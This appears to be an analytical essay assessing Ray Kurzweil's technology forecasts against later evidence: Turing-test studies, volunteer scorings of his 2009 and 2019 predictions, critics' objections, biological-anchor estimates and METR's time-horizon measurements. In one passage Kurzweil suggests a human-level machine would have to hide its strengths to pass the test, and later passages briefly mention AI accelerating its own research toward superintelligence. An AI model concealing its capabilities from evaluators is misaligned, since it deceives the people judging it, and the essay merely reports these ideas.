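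The 1999 book forecast that life expectancy in the United States would exceed 100 in 2019, but it was about 79. Kurzweil's 2005 forecasts for medicine also failed. He expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, by which time doctors would be able to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. He also expected nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, to repair the body from inside in the 2020s. In 2024 he declared the singularity on schedule without mentioning any of these missed dates.

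By then he had adopted a different measure, "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) compares his dates. In the 2024 book, "the most diligent and informed people" reach escape velocity around 2030, and medicine largely overcomes ageing by the end of the 2030s. In interviews in 2026, he put escape velocity at 2032, still six years away.

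The new forecast is also harder to check. Governments publish average life expectancy every year, but no statistic shows whether a careful minority has reached escape velocity. Confirming that would take decades of unusually low death rates in that group.

Kurzweil bases his early-2030s date on the claim that AI can design drugs and simulate their effects in hours, whereas clinical trials take years. Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, found that most of the relevant research was still in cells, animals or early human studies, and that much of it targeted particular diseases of old age. Faster drug discovery could help a great deal with those diseases. Showing that a treatment makes people live much longer is slower, because researchers have to wait to see how long people live. Other optimists give later dates. The longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey thinks the chances are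 about even by the mid-to-late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050. The gerontologist S. Jay Olshansky considers dramatic life extension implausible this century.

Kurzweil also moved his date for nanotechnology later, and now places it after human-level AI instead of before. In The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he expected its main breakthroughs around 2025, a few years before human-level AI. Nanobots would scan the brain in detail, which would help researchers copy its methods. In the 2024 book, he expects nanotechnology to mature during the 2030s, when AI will already be improving itself.

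### What 2029 means

Kurzweil's 1999 forecast for 2029 concerned the Turing test. In his 2006 essay, he gave the same year for "strong AI", which he defined as machine thinking that exceeds human thinking. In the 2017 statement, he said that "by 2029, computers will have human-level intelligence".

Kurzweil treated these as one prediction because he believed that only a machine with the full range of human intelligence could pass a valid test. In 2024 he added that such a machine would have to hide its strengths, because solving every mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. But his idea of human-level ability had always included more than a typed conversation can test. In the 2001 essay, it included musical talent and moving through the physical world.

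His bet with Kapor shows what he meant by a valid test. The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) published in *A wager on the Turing test*, call for three judges, one computer and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews all four contestants by text for two hours apiece, which makes twenty-four hours of interviews in all. The contestants may invent life stories. The computer has to meet two conditions:

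- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges rank the contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the people.

The ranking requirement is severe because even a machine indistinguishable from a person would sometimes rank below two of the humans by chance. The rules also require at least three trials in a session but don't set how many the computer must win, so a close result could be disputed. A committee with one member for each side and one neutral member settles the details. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

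Kurzweil has held other people's claims to a similar standard. When supporters of the chatbot Eugene Goostman claimed in 2014 that it had passed the Turing test, he published a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot, which he found lacking. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

The claims have since become much stronger. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each judge chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then pick the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 scored 56% with the same instructions. GPT-4o, the baseline, scored 21%, slightly below the 23% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.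 Popular AI (2026), in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, reported that the study appeared in the journal *PNAS* in May 2026 and that GPT-5 had passed by then too.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the exercise in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, about what guessing would produce.

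A stricter procedure gave the opposite result. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. GPT-4 is older than GPT-4.5, so the result is weak evidence of what the best systems could do under the same rules. But it suggests that a test's length and format strongly affect the outcome.

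Machines have therefore already done what the 1999 book forecast for 2029, if a short conversation counts as an apparently valid test. None of these experiments satisfies the wager, whose interviews last two hours instead of five minutes. The bet was still undecided in October 2025, when forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the prediction site Metaculus, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

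## Whether trends can forecast AI: the scored predictions and the debate

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is still open, but volunteers have scored his predictions for 2009 and 2019. They judged the 2009 predictions wrong about as often as right, while Kurzweil claimed a success rate of 86% or more. They judged about half of the 2019 predictions simply false.

### The predictions for 2009

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organised both assessments. In his *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), volunteers rated 172 statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. The table compares their verdicts with Kurzweil's.

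| Year predicted | Scored by | Statements | Right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% |
| 2009 | Kurzweil, another count | 147 | 86% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| 2009 | Volunteers from the website Youtopia | 172 | 30% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers, in 2020 | 105 | About 24% |

Kurzweil calculated the 94% figure in reply to Michael Anissimov, an admiring blogger who had listed seven predictions that looked wrong. He counted 89 of the 108 predictions as "entirely correct" and 13 more as "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. The book had named a year, so a stricter scorer would count those 13 as misses and get 82%.

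Much of the remaining gap comes from loose wording. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, complained in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) that most of the predictions had so many loopholes that they were nearly impossible to falsify. The book predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009. Kurzweil read "common" generously and insisted that they were, though a 2008 market survey expected such chips to have about a quarter of the memory market, and 6% of the rest, by 2015. On displays built into eyeglasses, he held critics to the book's exact text, answering that some existed and that he had never said they would be common.

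Armstrong's count has problems. The book predicted "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong treated these as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore scored 50% on a prediction whose only interesting part was wrong. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be true, put Kurzweil at 10–20% on a sample where Armstrong had found half the predictions at least partly true. Many statements also tend to be right or wrong together, because they all depend on chips getting cheaper.

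The judges were whoever volunteered, and nobody scored a rival forecaster on the same questions. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance because the predictions were so specific, but nobody knows what score chance would produce. Rennie doubted that Kurzweil's hits were very original. By 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers, three years before the Kurzweil book that admirers credit with foreseeing the public internet. One of Armstrong's readers remembered going through the 1999 book in high school and marking which predictions seemed right. The reader offered to look for the copy, and even those marks would have been a useful comparison.

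### The predictions for 2019

When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020, 34 people returned 3,078 ratings. About 50% were "false", 15% "weakly false", 12% "weakly true" and 12% "true". Some decline in accuracy is natural when forecasting twenty years ahead instead of ten.

The judges were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. These concerned virtual reality or lifelike telepresence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch. Kurzweil also did badly on the physical form of computers. He expected electronic memory to have fully replaced spinning disks, and carbon nanotube circuits to be widespread, but manufacturers still used silicon.

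Other errors were about adoption. Kurzweil expected most meetings, and most interactions between teachers and students, to take place remotely by 2019. Neither prediction came true until 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and schools. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people preferred to meet in person.

The best-rated prediction was that a human underclass would still be an issue, followed by one that privacy would remain a political problem despite strong encryption. Armstrong argued that both were far from obvious in 1999, but neither depends on an exponential trend. The software predictions are better evidence for Kurzweil. A commenter on the 2013 assessment noted in 2020 that speech recognition and conversational translation had become good only in the previous few years, and doubted that anyone could have predicted this by extending the methods of 1999.

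Kurzweil may have been right about what would happen but too early with his dates. If he was ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029, and if everything takes twice as long as he thought, they should be true by 2039. Armstrong didn't expect the delays to be so regular. He also pointed out that most of the predictions stay true once they come true. The score should therefore rise with time whether or not the theory behind the dates is right, so a better score in 2029 would be weak evidence for it.

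Kurzweil's trends outside computing did worse. In his 2001 talk for Edge, he described life expectancy as another exponential trend, rising by a few days a year in the 18th century, a few weeks a year in the 19th and over a hundred days a year by 2001. He expected that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year, but it wasn't. Longer lives do little to help doctors extend life further, whereas engineers can use faster computers to design even faster ones.

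### The objections of McCarthy, Allen and Greaves

Kurzweil's forecasts assume that progress accelerates and that the software of intelligence will arrive soon after the hardware. John McCarthy rejected both premises in his 2002 response for Edge. He thought everyday life had changed faster in the 19th century than in the 20th. Crossing North America took an expedition when the 19th century began, but by 1869 there was a railway. The same century brought the telegraph, anaesthesia and electric light. McCarthy suggested that people would find it much less stressful to give up 20th-century inventions for a month than 19th-century ones.

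Kurzweil had said in the talk that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply it by 2^10 = 1,024, which fits his claim that the 21st century would see almost a thousand times as much technical change as the 20th. But he had no unit for progress, so nobody can check this. People could at least try McCarthy's test, but it favours older inventions because newer ones depend on them, as computers depend on electricity.

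*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, now offers better evidence of acceleration in one field, AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase, which is very close to the feedback that Kurzweil described in 1999. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCarthy was also talking about daily life, where he could still be right.

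On software, McCarthy said that human-level AI needed fundamental new ideas, and nobody can predict when those will come. In the talk, Kurzweil had argued that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetition, and he estimated that compression would reduce it to 23 million, less than Microsoft Word. The genome sets up a process that wires the brain partly at random, and experience completes the wiring. This is a good argument that the recipe for a brain is short enough for people to handle, but it is little help in predicting how long they will take to find it.

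Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the software objection at greater length in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011). They argued that a "complexity brake" keeps brain science from advancing exponentially. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more they have to extend their theories. Allen and Greaves also argued that breakthroughs come irregularly.

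According to AI Impacts in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves's conclusion holds only if three routes to human-level AI all fail by 2045: understanding the brain in enough detail, duplicating a brain, and building an equivalent from scratch. AI Impacts thought the argument was hard to evaluate because Allen and Greaves gave no rates of progress. Even if progress is slow and much remains to be done, the work could take thirty years or three hundred.

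In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that he had written *The Singularity Is Near* to answer this sort of criticism and that Allen did not appear to have read it. He also cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors made solving it roughly 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms roughly 43,000 times. So software can improve faster than hardware, at least on a problem that mathematicians already know how to state exactly, but general intelligence was not such a problem.

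AI researchers made rapid progress by building systems from scratch, an approach from which Allen and Greaves expected little. They had written that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software". Researchers still lack that understanding, yet AI models now complete programming tasks that take skilled people more than a day. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but AI turned out not to depend on neuroscience. Kurzweil had also linked AI to neuroscience in 2005, so the outcome supports his dates more than his reasons for them.

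### What each trend has to assume

Even if a trend continues, it does not show when the singularity will happen. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in 2006 that the singularity will always seem near, because an exponential curve has the same shape at every point. In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil answered that the word did not imply infinite growth, and compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past. This clarification is reasonable, but it means a forecaster has to choose a level on the curve and explain why that level matters.

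Two later projects made the choice differently. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on "biological anchors". Since 2025, METR has measured the length of tasks that AI can complete.

| Forecast | What it extends | Level that matters | Main assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Calculations per second for $1,000 | One human brain | Software takes about ten more years | 2029 |
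| Cotra, 2020 | The largest training run anyone will pay for | Training needs estimated from biology | Biology gives a usable range for what AI needs | Even odds by about 2050 |
| METR, from 2025 | Length of task completed half the time | Left to the reader | Success on software tasks carries over to other work | None |

Kurzweil estimated what it takes to run a brain. Cotra estimated what it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs in growing up. At 10^15 operations per second for about 10^9 seconds, or some thirty years, that is

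10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations.

Her highest estimate, about 10^41, counted the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past. Her middle estimates were based on how much data a neural network of roughly the brain's size would need. She then projected how much training companies could afford as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms became more efficient.

A tenfold error in Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power would move his date by a few years, but Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, or about 56 doublings. At one doubling a year, choosing the wrong anchor could move the date by half a century.

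In December 2021 Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in an essay that called biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". Moravec had used a similar method to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued mainly that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI would arrive in the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also argued that new algorithms can cut the computation required by large and unpredictable amounts.

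Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the anchors were better for setting rough bounds than for picking a year. If someone finds a method much more efficient than evolution's, AI will arrive earlier than the estimate, and the report's warning that it could come this century will still hold. On this reading, the report remains useful for deciding whether to prepare but loses much of its value as a forecast. In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate to about 2040.

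Yudkowsky's criticism applies more strongly to Kurzweil than to Cotra, since Kurzweil relied on a single figure for the brain's computing power and did not estimate how much computation training would take. Yet Kurzweil's 2029 now looks like a better guess than Cotra's 2050. Part of that may be luck, since neither hardware nor software advanced quite as Kurzweil expected.

METR measures AI progress without reference to the brain. For METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Ordinary benchmarks are hard to extrapolate because tests difficult enough for future models don't exist yet. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that using human time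 avoids this problem by putting very different models on one scale.

In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it doubled every seven months. At that pace it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Early in 2026 the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* had noted the same pace and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

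The forecast date depends on the task length chosen. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, a little over six doublings from 27 hours. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach that level in the autumn of 2028. At the old pace, they would reach it in the middle of 2030. Both dates are simple extrapolations, and METR endorses neither.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, objected that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much. A small rise in score might reflect a huge gain in ability, and a large rise a small gain. Measuring in hours, as METR does, helps, but going from ten hours to twenty may not be as big an improvement as going from one to two, or may be a bigger one. Kurzweil's chart avoids this problem because calculations per second are a proper unit, but he still has to get from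 calculations to intelligence. METR measures something closer to intelligence, on a scale that is harder to interpret.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* noted that people often post the graph to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, though it measures software engineering. METR's November update included work that needs more judgment, and the models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

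### Recent forecasts and the pace of change

Kurzweil typically expected too much too soon, but over the past two years most forecasters have made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had correctly expected the main drivers of progress to keep working, but he predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and models reached 94% by September.

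This supports Kurzweil's habit of taking exponential trends seriously when experts find the result absurd. The habit is less useful for predicting dates, because Todd also extended trends and predicted much slower progress than occurred. Others expected progress to be too fast. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI speeding up its own development until it reached superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Eighteen months is also a short test of a method that Kurzweil used to forecast a century ahead.

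Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", published in November 2026, they argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities. They also saw a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Kurzweil had taken nearly the opposite view of society in the Edge talk, comparing ethical debates to stones in a stream that technology flows around.

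The 2019 scores support Kapoor and his co-authors. Kurzweil could get the direction of computing right and still be wrong about classrooms and meetings, because a price-performance curve doesn't show what teachers or employers will accept. He would have needed evidence about institutions as well as machines to predict when those changes would come. The argument has less force inside AI companies, which can use their own models as soon as they have built them. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, Kurzweil's feedback loop is already running there, with few of the delays that held back the changes he predicted elsewhere.
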